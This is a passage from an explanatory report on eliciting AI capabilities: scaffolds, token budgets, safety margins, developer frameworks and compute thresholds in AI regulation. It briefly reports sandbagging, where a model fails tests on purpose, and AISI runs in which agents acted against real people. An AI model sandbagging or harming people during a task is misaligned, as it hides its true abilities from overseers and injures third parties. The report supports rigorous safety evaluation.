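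Extra attempts also helped much less than independent attempts would have. Of the runs that submitted anything, 48.5% succeeded with the first file. From the third file onward, each new attempt had only about a 3% chance of success. It might help if the scaffold reported when the program rejected a file's format, since one of the models succeeded after it noticed and corrected the same mistake.

García-Carrasco and colleagues did not run a frontier model in their scaffold, so their study doesn't measure the exact gap between small and frontier models. The ten tasks come from the CyberGym benchmark, and Epoch AI reports that Mythos has nearly reached the maximum score on it. The best small models in the study succeeded in 21 of 30 runs, but the researchers deliberately included some tasks that frontier agents rarely solve, so that figure is not directly comparable with a score on the full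 benchmark.

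## Why dangerous-capability evaluations can score a model too low

Scores in the vulnerability tests above depended heavily on time limits, hints and scaffolds. The same is true when developers and governments test models for dangerous abilities, where a misleadingly low score can lead a company to release a model without the safeguards it needs.

*Elicitation* is the effort testers make to bring out the best performance a model can reach on a task. *Under-elicitation* means testing a model in a way that leaves reachable performance unmeasured. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists the usual techniques, most of which are the scaffolding methods described in earlier sections. (AISI is the UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests leading models.)

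### What it takes to rule a danger out

A model that breaks into a test network can probably break into others like it. A failure is harder to interpret, because the model may lack the ability or the testers may not have brought it out. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that tests therefore set a lower bound on a model's abilities but no upper bound. Nobody has a principled way to tell whether a better scaffold or more training would let the model succeed. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise treats the worst behavior found in testing as a lower bound.

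Tests can still support the narrower conclusion that nobody who could get access to the model could do much better with it than the testers did, which is what a developer needs to show to rule out misuse. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* describes the "red team" of testers as a substitute for the attackers. A red team of 100 full-time contractors probably has more people and more skill than all the lone terrorists who might try to use the model. If the team fails, the terrorists probably would too, but its failure is much weaker evidence that a government's hacking agency would fail.

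Testers can also have advantages that attackers lack, such as a version of the model that doesn't refuse dangerous requests, or permission to train it further on the task. Barnett and Thiergart point out that these advantages disappear if someone steals the weights or the developer publishes them.

Open weights create a second problem, because attackers can keep the model while scaffolds improve, and no red team can anticipate everything that researchers will publish over the next few years. If a model runs only on the developer's servers, the developer can retest it as methods improve and add safeguards when needed. The developer can't add safeguards to copies that other people have downloaded, so danger is hardest to rule out for open models, including the small ones in this report.

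A model might also fail a test on purpose, which researchers call *sandbagging*. When assessing the risk of misuse, testers only have to worry about abilities that people could bring out. But Barnett and Thiergart warn that a model acting on its own might use abilities that no tester could bring out.

### Scores that rose without a new model

One of the clearest early cases of under-elicitation involved GPT-4 Turbo. In a test called CyberSecEval 2, the model exploited only 5% of a set of memory flaws. A project called Naptime then gave the same model a different scaffold, and it exploited 71% with one attempt and all of them with several. The first score therefore underestimated the model at least fourteenfold on this test.

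That improvement took a scaffold designed by experts. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) tested how much an open model could improve without expert help or a stronger model. The researchers, mostly at Princeton University, ran Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct on 36 exercises from a hacking competition for high school students. They gave the model more attempts and longer runs, and let it rewrite its prompts after failures, train on its own successes and redesign its scaffold.

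The model solved 58% of the exercises with the basic scaffold and one attempt at each. The best method raised that to above 80% for less than $36 of computing time. Wei and colleagues recommend that testers keep increasing the number of attempts and the length of runs until scores stop rising, and that they provide evidence of this plateau.

The large gain depended on being able to restart after a failure and to know for certain when an attempt had worked. Competition exercises allow both. Many real targets react to failed attempts, for example by locking an account, and the methods helped much less in that setting. Still, a score from one attempt in a basic scaffold clearly understated what this model could do.

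### How the token budget changes the score

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), from AISI, is the most thorough study of budgets. It tested three generations of models from two companies (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6, and GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4) on up to 100 tasks from each of five benchmarks, all in the same simple scaffold. It also used earlier results from two hacking tests, which brought the total to 12 models.

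The researchers made three changes to the usual way of testing:

- *Larger budgets*: each run could use 5 million to 30 million tokens, or up to 100 million in the hacking tests.
- *Compaction*: when the record of a run grew too long, the model summarized the earlier part and continued.
- *Repeated submissions*: the model could submit up to 999 answers in one run, which ended early if it kept giving the same answer.

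Each model made five runs per task on the five main benchmarks under each of two feedback conditions. In one, the model was told only that its answer had been saved. In the other, it was told whether the answer was right or, on HealthBench, given a partial score. In the hacking tests, the model was always told whether it had succeeded.

The table shows how much the average score rose between the highest budget in common use and the study's limit. The last column gives the gain per tenfold increase in tokens, because the budgets rose by very different factors.

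| Benchmark | Usual budget | Study's limit | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (research-level mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
| HealthBench Hard | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

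Scores on Terminal-Bench were still climbing quickly for all six models. The remaining gain there looks close to zero, but the budget rose by less than half. Some published tests also use much smaller budgets than those in the table. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that increasing the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%.

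On HealthBench, every model leveled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. AISI's explanation is that more compute helps when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code, and helps little when feedback is weak. McFadyen and colleagues add that the scaffold or the grading might be responsible. The plateau applies only to single long runs. When they divided the same token budget among ten separate runs and counted a task as solved if any run passed, the success rate on HealthBench rose from 50% to 78%. To benefit, a user would have to recognize the best of the ten answers.

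The main results need the same caution, because a run counted as a success if any of its submissions was correct, even when the model received no feedback. The scores are therefore a form of coverage. Counting only the first or last submission lowered the scores on most benchmarks. This matters less for hacking, because an attacker can usually tell whether an attack has worked.

Repeated submissions raised scores on all five main benchmarks, by 6 to 17 points on average. Feedback made the largest difference on Humanity's Last Exam, where resubmitting added 25 points with feedback and 9 without. Feedback had no significant effect on three of the other benchmarks.

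One of the two hacking tests consisted of 71 "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model had to find a hidden piece of text by exploiting a weakness. All ten models tested on it were still improving at 50 million tokens. The other test, called The Last Ones, was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Three of the five models tested on it were still improving at 100 million tokens.

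Models can solve some tasks only with a very large token budget. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes an earlier experiment with the security company Irregular, in which models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after passing 10 million tokens. A tester who stopped at 10 million would have recorded those tasks as beyond the models' ability. The average run with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10, which many attackers could afford.

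McFadyen and colleagues consider their results a conservative lower bound because they used one simple scaffold and did not tune it to any benchmark. Some results are imprecise. FrontierMath contributed only 12 tasks, and gains there and on Humanity's Last Exam varied widely between models.

### Time horizons

Budgets also affect time horizons, the measure of task length introduced earlier with METR's work. AISI calculates an 80% horizon for hacking, the length of task a model should complete four times out of five. It estimates how long each task would take a human expert, using timed attempts for over a third of the tasks and expert judgment for the rest. It then fits a curve to the model's success rate at different task lengths and finds where the curve crosses 80%.

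AISI normally limits these tests to 2.5 million tokens per task. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* acknowledges that this understates what models can do, but the fixed limit lets AISI compare new models with old ones. With 50 million tokens, the estimated time horizon of the best models rises from about 2 hours to about 14. The estimated trend over the past year also becomes about 60% steeper, so a fixed budget can also understate how fast models are improving.

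The 14-hour figure is less certain than the direction of the change. The longest task in AISI's set takes an expert about 12 hours, and only six tasks take 8 hours or more, so the estimate probably extrapolates beyond the tasks AISI can test.

There is good reason to expect a rise, though, because AISI found that the tokens an agent needs increase roughly in proportion to the time a human needs. A fixed budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. The Last Ones would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model finished it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

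### Newer models gain most from long runs

If every model's score rises with the budget, larger budgets alone won't help weak models catch up. In McFadyen and colleagues' study, newer models solved more of the hard tasks, and did so more consistently, and larger budgets often widened their lead. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models leveled off early, while the later ones generally kept improving.

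*Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman, 2026) proposes that early reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 probably benefited from extra tokens only up to the length of the longest answers they had produced in training. Some recent models keep improving well past that point, which makes it harder for testers to know when to stop.

These findings count against the idea that a small model can catch up just by running longer. But the evidence is indirect, because the study compared generations of models and included no small ones. Small models also improve from one generation to the next, as the Qwen models did in the test of triggering known flaws.

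Unlike long runs, splitting a budget among ten separate runs helped newer models less than older ones on all five main benchmarks. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 did worse with ten short runs than with one long one. The pattern is rough because it rests on only six models, but it fits the earlier evidence that repeated attempts can narrow the gap between weaker and stronger models when somebody can pick out the correct attempt. Long tasks that need sustained work seem to favor the stronger model.

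### What developers promise

Developers now acknowledge under-elicitation in their safety frameworks, but mostly do not specify how much elicitation is enough. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how the company complies with European and Californian rules. In it, OpenAI promises to "treat one-time capability elicitations in a frontier model as a lower-bound" because scaffolds keep improving. It also promises "appropriate safety margins" but does not give their size. The company says it has treated models as dangerous when it could not rule the danger out.

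In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out critical hacking ability in a forthcoming model, Astra. After further tests, it concluded in *Path to Astra*, published in September, that the model did meet the Critical threshold. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on severe risks, a model at that level requires safeguards even during development. OpenAI is rewriting that policy, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026).

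Such policies can underestimate a model because of the order in which companies run the tests. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* explains that OpenAI runs cheap, automated evaluations often and rigorous "Deep Dives" less often. Another company's framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), commits it to strong elicitation only if preliminary tests "cannot rule out proficiency in hazardous capabilities". If the preliminary tests use a poor scaffold, a dangerous model could pass them and never undergo the stronger tests. The 2025 review gave that framework half marks for elicitation because the framework listed methods such as fine-tuning and tool use but did not compare them with what attackers might do.

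The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July promises to "put significant effort into investigating" the case that its models are risky. Anthropic says it can't yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. Its rules for public Risk Reports set no minimum budget, number of attempts or scaffold quality, though they do provide for outside experts to review some of the reports.

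The European Union's Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they meet the AI Act's duties, goes further. It asks for state-of-the-art elicitation that at least matches what relevant attackers could manage. It also asks developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, note that the Code does not specify what this means in practice. They propose three levels:

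| Level | What evaluators can do with the model | Information they receive |
|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Send prompts and read the outputs | minimal |
| AL2 | See some of its internal workings, such as the probabilities it assigns to tokens | substantial |
| AL3 | Inspect it fully and train it further | comprehensive |

Evaluators who get only the public version of a model may mistake refusals and rate limits for a lack of ability. Short testing periods can also lower scores. Charnock and colleagues report that AISI and the nonprofit Apollo Research had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, which leaves little time to build and debug a good scaffold.

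Some access has improved since. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would work inside the company. However, their task is to assess alignment, safeguards and monitoring, not to find the upper limit of a model's dangerous abilities.

### Whether smaller models get tested

Developers test some smaller models, but their commitments vary. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers only models that the law classes as frontier or systemic-risk models, so its scope depends on legal compute thresholds. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* does not. Before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models in 2025, OpenAI trained the larger one, which has 5.1 billion active parameters, to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. According to the model card, even this version did not reach the company's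 High threshold.

Anthropic's Risk Reports cover all of its publicly released models, whatever their size. But Anthropic expects to "analyze similar models collectively rather than individually", so a small model may not get its own full set of tests. Grouping is reasonable if the strongest model in the group is safe and the others are weaker at everything. But the others aren't always weaker at everything. AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks.

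These promises bind only the companies that make them. Much of the public evidence on small open models comes instead from researchers and security companies, including Wei and colleagues and the groups that joined the Mythos dispute. Few had the budget or expertise to convincingly imitate a determined attacker.

### Safety margins and re-testing

A *safety margin* allows for the difference between what testers measured and what attackers might achieve. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens but might reach 30% with 50 million, which could put it over a threshold.

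Suppose a developer requires safeguards for any model that can solve 50% of 100 hacking tasks. With 2.5 million tokens per task, a new model solves 20%. In trial runs, each doubling of the token budget adds about 4 percentage points, a steady rise like the one AISI observed. The developer thinks attackers could pay for 40 million tokens per task, or four more doublings, and that better scaffolds will add about 8 points before the next test.

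| Part of the estimate | Points |
|---|---|
| Measured score | 20 |
| Gain from a larger budget | 16 |
| Gain from better scaffolds | 8 |
| Allowance for sampling error (two standard errors) | 8 |
| Total | 52 |

The score is far below the threshold, but the developer can't rule out that the model will cross it. At this budget, the model would have to score below about 18% to pass. (Adding the gains is cautious, because a better scaffold and a larger budget may partly do the same job.)

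The developer could now add safeguards or run a better test. Suppose it tests the model with the full 40 million tokens, so it no longer needs to estimate the gain from a larger budget, and measures 30%. Adding 8 points for expected scaffold improvements and about 9 for sampling error gives 47%, so the model passes until scaffolds improve by more than expected.

That result is valid only for a limited time. If scaffolds add 8 points every six months, they will have added 24 points after a year and a half, raising the estimate to 54% even without sampling error. A company that controls the model can test it again before then. If it plans to publish the weights, it has to include all those future gains in the margin from the start.

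A model can also change while keeping the same name. AISI received a later version of Claude Mythos Preview that completed Cooling Tower, a simulated attack no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

### The costs of strong elicitation

Strong elicitation can be expensive. At $10 per run, five runs on each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,600 per model, a small amount for a large developer. But AISI's *Optimal stopping* (2026) reports that some frontier evaluations now need hundreds of millions of tokens, while faster releases leave less time for testing. A developer with dozens of small models might reasonably object to testing each one this way.

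Testers can run fewer trials by stopping early when results are clear. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes a tool that removed 57–97% of the planned trials in an example evaluation without changing its overall conclusions. But each run on a hard task still has to be long enough for the model to succeed. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) instead suggests studying a few long runs closely, with people helping the agent past irrelevant obstacles. That gives a poor estimate of average performance but a better idea of what a determined user could achieve.

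A more serious objection to strong elicitation is that it can cause harm. To test a model realistically, evaluators may give it the tools an attacker would have. AISI gave agents internet access for this reason, and its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that in a few runs the agents acted against real people. AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests, restricted internet access and began monitoring runs in real time. Safer tests may be less realistic, which would bring back some of the risk of under-elicitation.

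Elicitation research can also spread dangerous abilities, since attackers can use a published scaffold as easily as a red team can. Charnock and colleagues add that evaluators with deep access could leak methods for bypassing a model's safeguards. Testers can reduce this risk by keeping the most effective scaffolds and prompts private.

Evaluators can publish the budget, the number of attempts and whether scores were still rising at the end without giving attackers much help. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that without such details, a claim about what a model can do is a claim about one test setup. The details also let readers see whether a low score came from a weak model or a small budget.

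## Whether scaffolding defeats thresholds on training compute

Laws often require developers to test a model for dangerous abilities only if its training compute exceeds a threshold. None of the main rules counts the compute that people later use to run the model in a scaffold, so scaffolding doesn't change whether a model exceeds the threshold, however much it improves the model.

How much scaffolding undermines a training-compute threshold depends on what the threshold is for. Scaffolds improve large models as well as small ones, so a threshold can still identify the most advanced models. It is much less reliable as a sign that every model below it is harmless, partly because of scaffolds but probably more because of better training methods.

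### What each rule counts

| Rule | Training compute | What it triggers | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 10²³ FLOP | documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of the training data | in force |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | 10²⁵ FLOP | notification, testing, risk reduction, incident reports and cybersecurity | in force |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | published safety frameworks, transparency reports and incident reports | in force |
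| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ operations | much the same as in California | takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10²⁶ operations | reports to the government, including results of safety tests | revoked |
| MIRI's proposed international agreement | 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | official approval above the lower limit, a ban above the higher one | proposal |

In the European Union, the 10²³ figure is a rule of thumb from the European Commission's guidelines for models that generate language or turn text into images or video. The AI Act itself sets the 10²⁵ figure. The law presumes that a model above it has "high-impact capabilities", and the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model has crossed or will cross the threshold. The developer can try to rebut the presumption by showing that the model is not among the most advanced. The Commission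 can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, if the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent.

For the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold, developers add up the compute for everything meant to improve the model before deployment, including generating private synthetic data. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the total includes the compute used to generate all 100. The guidelines let developers leave out the compute for testing the model and for generating publicly accessible synthetic data.

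A company that modifies someone else's model takes on the legal duties of a model developer only if the modification is very large. The Commission's yardstick is a third of the compute used to train the original model. For Qwen3-8B, that is about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, enough to train the model on another 12 trillion tokens. If the company can't find out or estimate the original compute, it uses a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a systemic-risk model and a third of 10²³ FLOP for any other general-purpose model. Adding a scaffold involves no training, so it never counts towards this threshold.

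The Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since August 2026. It can also change the 10²⁵ training-compute threshold without a new law, and the Act, as reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, gives better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons to do so. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany had pushed for a higher threshold to spare local firms. According to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026), tens of models were about to cross the threshold by April 2026, but the Commission had not committed to updating it. In September 2026, *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) still listed 10²⁵ as the threshold in force.

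California's threshold covers the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other "material modifications", according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). New York amended its law in March 2026 to match California's more closely. Companies that only use, host or build applications on other developers' models are not "frontier developers" under the New York law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). A company that only builds a scaffold around someone else's model therefore has no duties under that law, even if the model is far above the threshold.

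New York opened its registration portal in November. According to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026), developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours and face fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois has also passed a law on frontier models, which applies from 2027.

The vetoed California bill SB 1047 came closest to mentioning scaffolds because, as Pistillo and Villalobos note, it would have covered a copy of a regulated model "combined with other software". But the original model had to be trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of more than $100 million, so a small model in a scaffold would still have been exempt.

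MIRI's proposal is much stricter because it is meant to halt the development of superintelligence until developers can build it safely. As Ruiloba Portilla summarizes it, the proposal would require approval and oversight for training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP and ban larger ones. It would also ban using more than 10²³ FLOP to further train a finished model.

### Three systems under these rules

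The table compares Qwen3-8B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, each in a scaffold, with a current frontier model that has a large inference budget. The frontier model is assumed to have taken more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train.

| System | Training compute | EU general-purpose duties | EU systemic-risk presumption | California and New York | MIRI's ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B with scaffold | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | yes | no | no | yes |
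| gpt-oss-120b with scaffold | about 4.9 × 10²⁴ | yes | no | no | yes |
| Frontier model with large budget | over 10²⁶ | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Neither the scaffold nor the large budget changes any entry in the table. The duties listed there fall on the companies that trained the models. In the EU, a business that puts Qwen3-8B in a scaffold and sells the result may have duties as the provider of an AI *system*, but Alibaba remains the provider of the model.

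Adding inference compute to the training total would change very little. At a million tokens per task, a scaffold would have to run Qwen3-8B on about 500 million tasks for the combined total to reach 10²⁵ FLOP. A rule would have to weight each inference operation far more heavily than each training operation to reflect a scaffold's effect on the model's ability.

A model's total number of parameters doesn't determine which rules apply. The training compute estimate for gpt-oss-120b may be too high, but the model would be above MIRI's limit and below the EU's threshold even if OpenAI had trained it on only 36 trillion tokens, the number Alibaba used for Qwen3. It is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only 5.1 billion parameters per token. A model that used 100 billion parameters per token would cross the EU threshold after about 17 trillion training tokens.

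MIRI's limit would have made it illegal to train Qwen3-8B, a model that can run on one graphics card. The limit would allow an 8-billion-parameter model to train on at most about 21 trillion tokens, fewer than Qwen3-8B used.

### The argument against thresholds

The argument that scaffolding defeats these rules has five premises:

1. Lawmakers use training compute as a stand-in for danger.
2. Scaffolds add no training compute.
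3. Scaffolds can lift models below the line to the ability of models above it.
4. They can do this in dangerous domains.
5. The people lawmakers are worried about can afford it.

If all five are true, the rules miss models that they were meant to catch.

Sara Hooker made an early version of this argument in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). Pistillo and Villalobos quote her observation that thresholds ignore many large improvements because "they don't contribute to training FLOP". They also quote the legal scholar Sandra Wachter, who warns that a threshold encourages developers to get their models under it without making them less dangerous.

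Ord put the argument most strongly in early 2025, when he suggested that a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP might use 10,000 times the normal inference compute and perform like a model trained with 10²⁷ FLOP. The first figure is well below the EU's threshold, and the second is well above California's. Ord wrote that this possibility "threatens to break this entire approach".

### What training compute stands in for

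The European Commission calls training compute an "imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities". It works best for comparing models from the same period. Ruiloba Portilla found that models with more training compute scored higher at every token budget, and the Qwen models described earlier ranked roughly in order of training compute.

Critics dispute this. According to Ansari, Hooker argues that the relationship between compute and risk is unstable, and that more compute does not always mean more risk. Ansari goes further, calling it "empirically false at the frontier" that training compute determines capability. Ansari is clearly right if "determines" means that nothing else matters, since tools and longer reasoning can greatly change what a model does. But training compute only has to be informative to serve as a proxy, and it still is among models of the same date.

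A more basic problem with the premise is that the laws don't all use compute as a proxy for danger. The AI Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". A model can meet that definition without being especially dangerous, or be dangerous and not meet it because other models are far more capable. The Commission's guidelines state that the definition does not refer to a fixed level of capability. MIRI's limits, by contrast, are meant to keep every model below a level at which it could become dangerous.

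### Compute that the rules leave out

A scaffold adds no training compute if people use it only with a finished model. But when a developer uses a scaffold to produce training data, the EU rules count much of the compute used to produce that data. In the earlier example, where the developer kept one attempt in 50, including this compute would raise the recorded total for that stage almost eighteenfold.

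Distillation leaves a larger gap. Pistillo and Villalobos describe a developer that trains a large "incognito" model, never sells it, and uses it to teach a smaller one that stays below the threshold. They estimate that this kind of reuse can cut the compute needed for a given ability by up to about a factor of ten. The Commission's guidelines, published after their paper, do not close this gap. Pistillo and Villalobos would instead regulate the small model whenever its teacher is above the threshold, or apply a threshold ten times lower to models made this way.

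They also recommend counting fine-tuning once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute, since that is roughly where they see a measurable gain in general ability. California's law already counts all fine-tuning. They estimate that adding new parameters to a trained model instead of starting from scratch saves 20–76% of the compute, and they would lower the threshold to match.

Their proposal for inference is the most relevant to scaffolds, although they list scaffolding itself as a subject for later research. They would convert unusually high inference compute into the training compute it replaces, then add that to the model's actual training compute. In their example, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP normally uses about 10¹¹ FLOP for inference, but its developer uses 10¹⁵. They treat the excess as equivalent to a hundredfold increase in training compute, so the model counts as 10²⁶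 FLOP and exceeds the EU threshold.

The example gives the increase from 10¹¹ to 10¹⁵ FLOP as three orders of magnitude, but it is four. A bigger problem is that the starting point is too low. A model trained in the standard way with 10²⁴ FLOP has about 90 billion parameters, so generating a single token takes roughly 10¹¹ FLOP. The model would reach 10¹⁵ FLOP after about 5,500 tokens, which a reasoning model can easily write in answer to one hard question. Almost any serious use of the model would therefore exceed the limit. A workable rule would have to start from the compute used for an answer of normal length, and regulators would have to decide that length for each kind of task.

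Ord objects on principle to thresholds that include inference. He argues that they would regulate dangerous uses, whereas existing thresholds regulate dangerous objects. The same weights would be legal in one scaffold and restricted in another. The developer of an open model would have no way of knowing which scaffolds people were using.

### Reaching the ability of models above the line

The table shows the compute-equivalent gain each of the two smaller models would need to perform like a typical model trained at each threshold.

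| Model | Gain needed to reach 10²⁵ | Gain needed to reach 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 6 times | 59 times |
| gpt-oss-120b | 2 times | 20 times |

In the coding experiment at the start of this report, the scaffold improved a 7-billion-parameter model about as much as an 8-fold increase in training compute would have. A gain of that size would put both models above the EU threshold but below the 10²⁶ threshold in California and New York. Some techniques gave larger gains on mathematics or coding, and many gave almost none on other tasks. The premise is therefore plausible for the EU threshold on tasks where the scaffold can check answers, but less plausible for the higher threshold and for general ability.

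Ord's jump from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP requires a 1,000-fold gain. He based it on a rule of thumb that each tenfold increase in inference is worth about 0.7 of a tenfold increase in training, so four tenfold increases in inference would be worth almost three in training. The weak point is the assumption that the rule holds across a 10,000-fold increase in inference. Ord acknowledged that many techniques stop helping well before that, though he expected developers to keep extending their limits.

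Ruiloba Portilla concludes that the plateaus in his data "slightly undermine" Ord's worry and that thresholds remain useful. He also recommends that regulators allow for gains from inference when they set thresholds, and continue to monitor whether those gains still depend on training compute. His conclusion is a reasonable reading of his results, but his data don't include repeated attempts with checking, the method most likely to produce a very large jump, so they can't rule one out.

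By October 2025, Ord had softened his view. He wrote that inference scaling "complicates" the use of thresholds but does not necessarily mean regulators should abandon them. His main reason was that models with large amounts of training compute can benefit from inference too, so the most capable models will probably still be above the thresholds. The controlled comparisons in this report support him, since the larger model usually stayed ahead when researchers gave the same scaffold to a small model and a much larger one.

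### Dangerous domains

Hacking provides the best evidence that scaffolds can make models below the compute threshold more capable in a dangerous domain. Better use of inference helped Qwen2.5-Coder-32B solve many more high-school hacking exercises, and AISLE's scaffold helped gpt-oss-20b tell flawed FreeBSD code from the repaired version. Both models are below the EU threshold. Ruiloba Portilla puts gpt-oss-20b's training compute at about 5.5 × 10²³ FLOP, an eighteenth of that threshold.

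These abilities are useful to an attacker, but no public test shows a small model building exploits as well as Claude Mythos Preview does. Some of the best evidence for this premise is therefore about finding flaws, which also helps defenders.

OpenAI's test of gpt-oss-120b counts against the premise more directly. OpenAI gave the model extra training meant to make it dangerous, and it still did not reach the company's High threshold in biology or hacking. But the test took place in 2025, and because the weights are public, attackers can combine them with newer methods.

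Scaffolding may bring smaller gains in biology than in hacking, because extra inference helps most when answers are easy to check. An agent planning a laboratory procedure can't tell whether the procedure works until somebody carries it out and reports the result, which takes time, skill and materials. A scaffold can still help with work that can be checked quickly, such as writing analysis software or searching the literature. None of the studies covered in this report measures how much scaffolding would help a small model with the rest.

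### Who can afford it

Pistillo and Villalobos doubt that many companies would use extra inference to avoid regulation, because it makes every answer more expensive. The objection is strong when a company has millions of users.

The objection is much weaker for an attacker, who may need only one success. Ord makes this point about people seeking help with chemical or biological weapons. They care about a handful of tasks, so they can use far more inference compute on each, which puts more models within their reach.

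This can take little compute. By a rough calculation, a thousand-token answer from Qwen3-8B takes about 1.6 × 10¹³ FLOP, so a million such answers would take 1.6 × 10¹⁹. A single A100 chip could perform that many in about 14 hours at its theoretical top speed, or in three days at a fifth of that speed. The two hacking studies above each cost less than $100 in computing.

The cost of computing is therefore not much of a barrier to a few targeted tasks, but a lack of skill may be. Experts designed most of the scaffolds in the hacking studies, and somebody had to separate real flaws from false alarms. Published scaffolds reduce the need for design skill, because an attacker can download one, but someone still has to sort the results unless the task comes with a reliable test.

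### Finding the frontier or a level of danger

Scaffolds could improve small models a lot without necessarily making every threshold fail. Suppose a small model scores 40 on a scale of hacking ability and a large one scores 70. If a scaffold adds 25 points to the small model and 20 to the large one, they then score 65 and 90.

If the law is meant to find the most advanced models, scaffolding changes little. Scaffolds help large models too, so the large model is still well ahead, and a compute threshold set between the two still separates them correctly. But suppose that any system scoring above 60 can cause serious harm. Without scaffolds, only the large model was dangerous. Now both are, and the threshold misses the small one, however much scaffolds also help the large one.

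The two purposes also call for different comparisons. To see whether scaffolds change the ranking of models, testers have to give the small and large models the same scaffold. To see whether a small model has become dangerous, they have to test whether it can do the harmful task in the best scaffold an attacker could use, regardless of the large model's score. A study can therefore show that large models always stay ahead without settling whether a small model is dangerous.

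The AI Act's systemic-risk threshold is mainly meant to identify frontier models. Its definition refers to the most advanced models, and the Commission expects the required level of capability to rise over time. California's and New York's laws also target "frontier" developers. MIRI's proposal, by contrast, depends on a fixed level of danger. If it stopped everyone from training models above 10²⁴ FLOP, scaffolds and better algorithms would become the main ways to make AI more capable. Gains from scaffolds would therefore matter most under MIRI's proposal, which has the lowest limit.

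Lawmakers don't fully separate the purposes. They want to regulate the frontier because they expect the most advanced models to pose the greatest risks. *California SB 53* (2025) recognizes the limits of that approach, finding that models "behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk" in future and that this may require further legislation.

Even if a regulator banned every scaffold, a fixed threshold would still let through more and more capable models, because the training compute needed for a given ability is falling. Epoch AI's best guess is that it falls about tenfold each year. At that rate, ability that took 10²⁵ FLOP in 2023 might take only about 10²² in 2026, without a scaffold. A scaffold worth eight times the training compute would match about 11 months of this progress, or between about 6 months and 3 years using the ends of Epoch AI's range.

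To keep identifying frontier models, the EU's threshold should therefore rise as developers train larger models, so that it doesn't cover dozens of ordinary ones. France and Germany wanted this change. But to catch a fixed level of danger, the threshold should fall as scaffolds and training methods improve. Lowering it to 10²⁴ FLOP would give Qwen3-8B's developer the duties that now apply only to developers of systemic-risk models. According to Pistillo and Villalobos, fewer than 20 organizations had trained a model above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2024, and fewer than 40 had trained one above 10²⁴. Hundreds of models were already above 10²³, so lowering the threshold further would quickly make the rule harder to enforce.

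### Thresholds as a first filter

Heim and Koessler's strongest defense of thresholds is that they only select models for closer inspection. Regulators can't run demanding tests on every released model, and before training there is no model to test. On this view, a threshold does not certify that the models below it are safe, so finding a dangerous one does not refute the case for thresholds.

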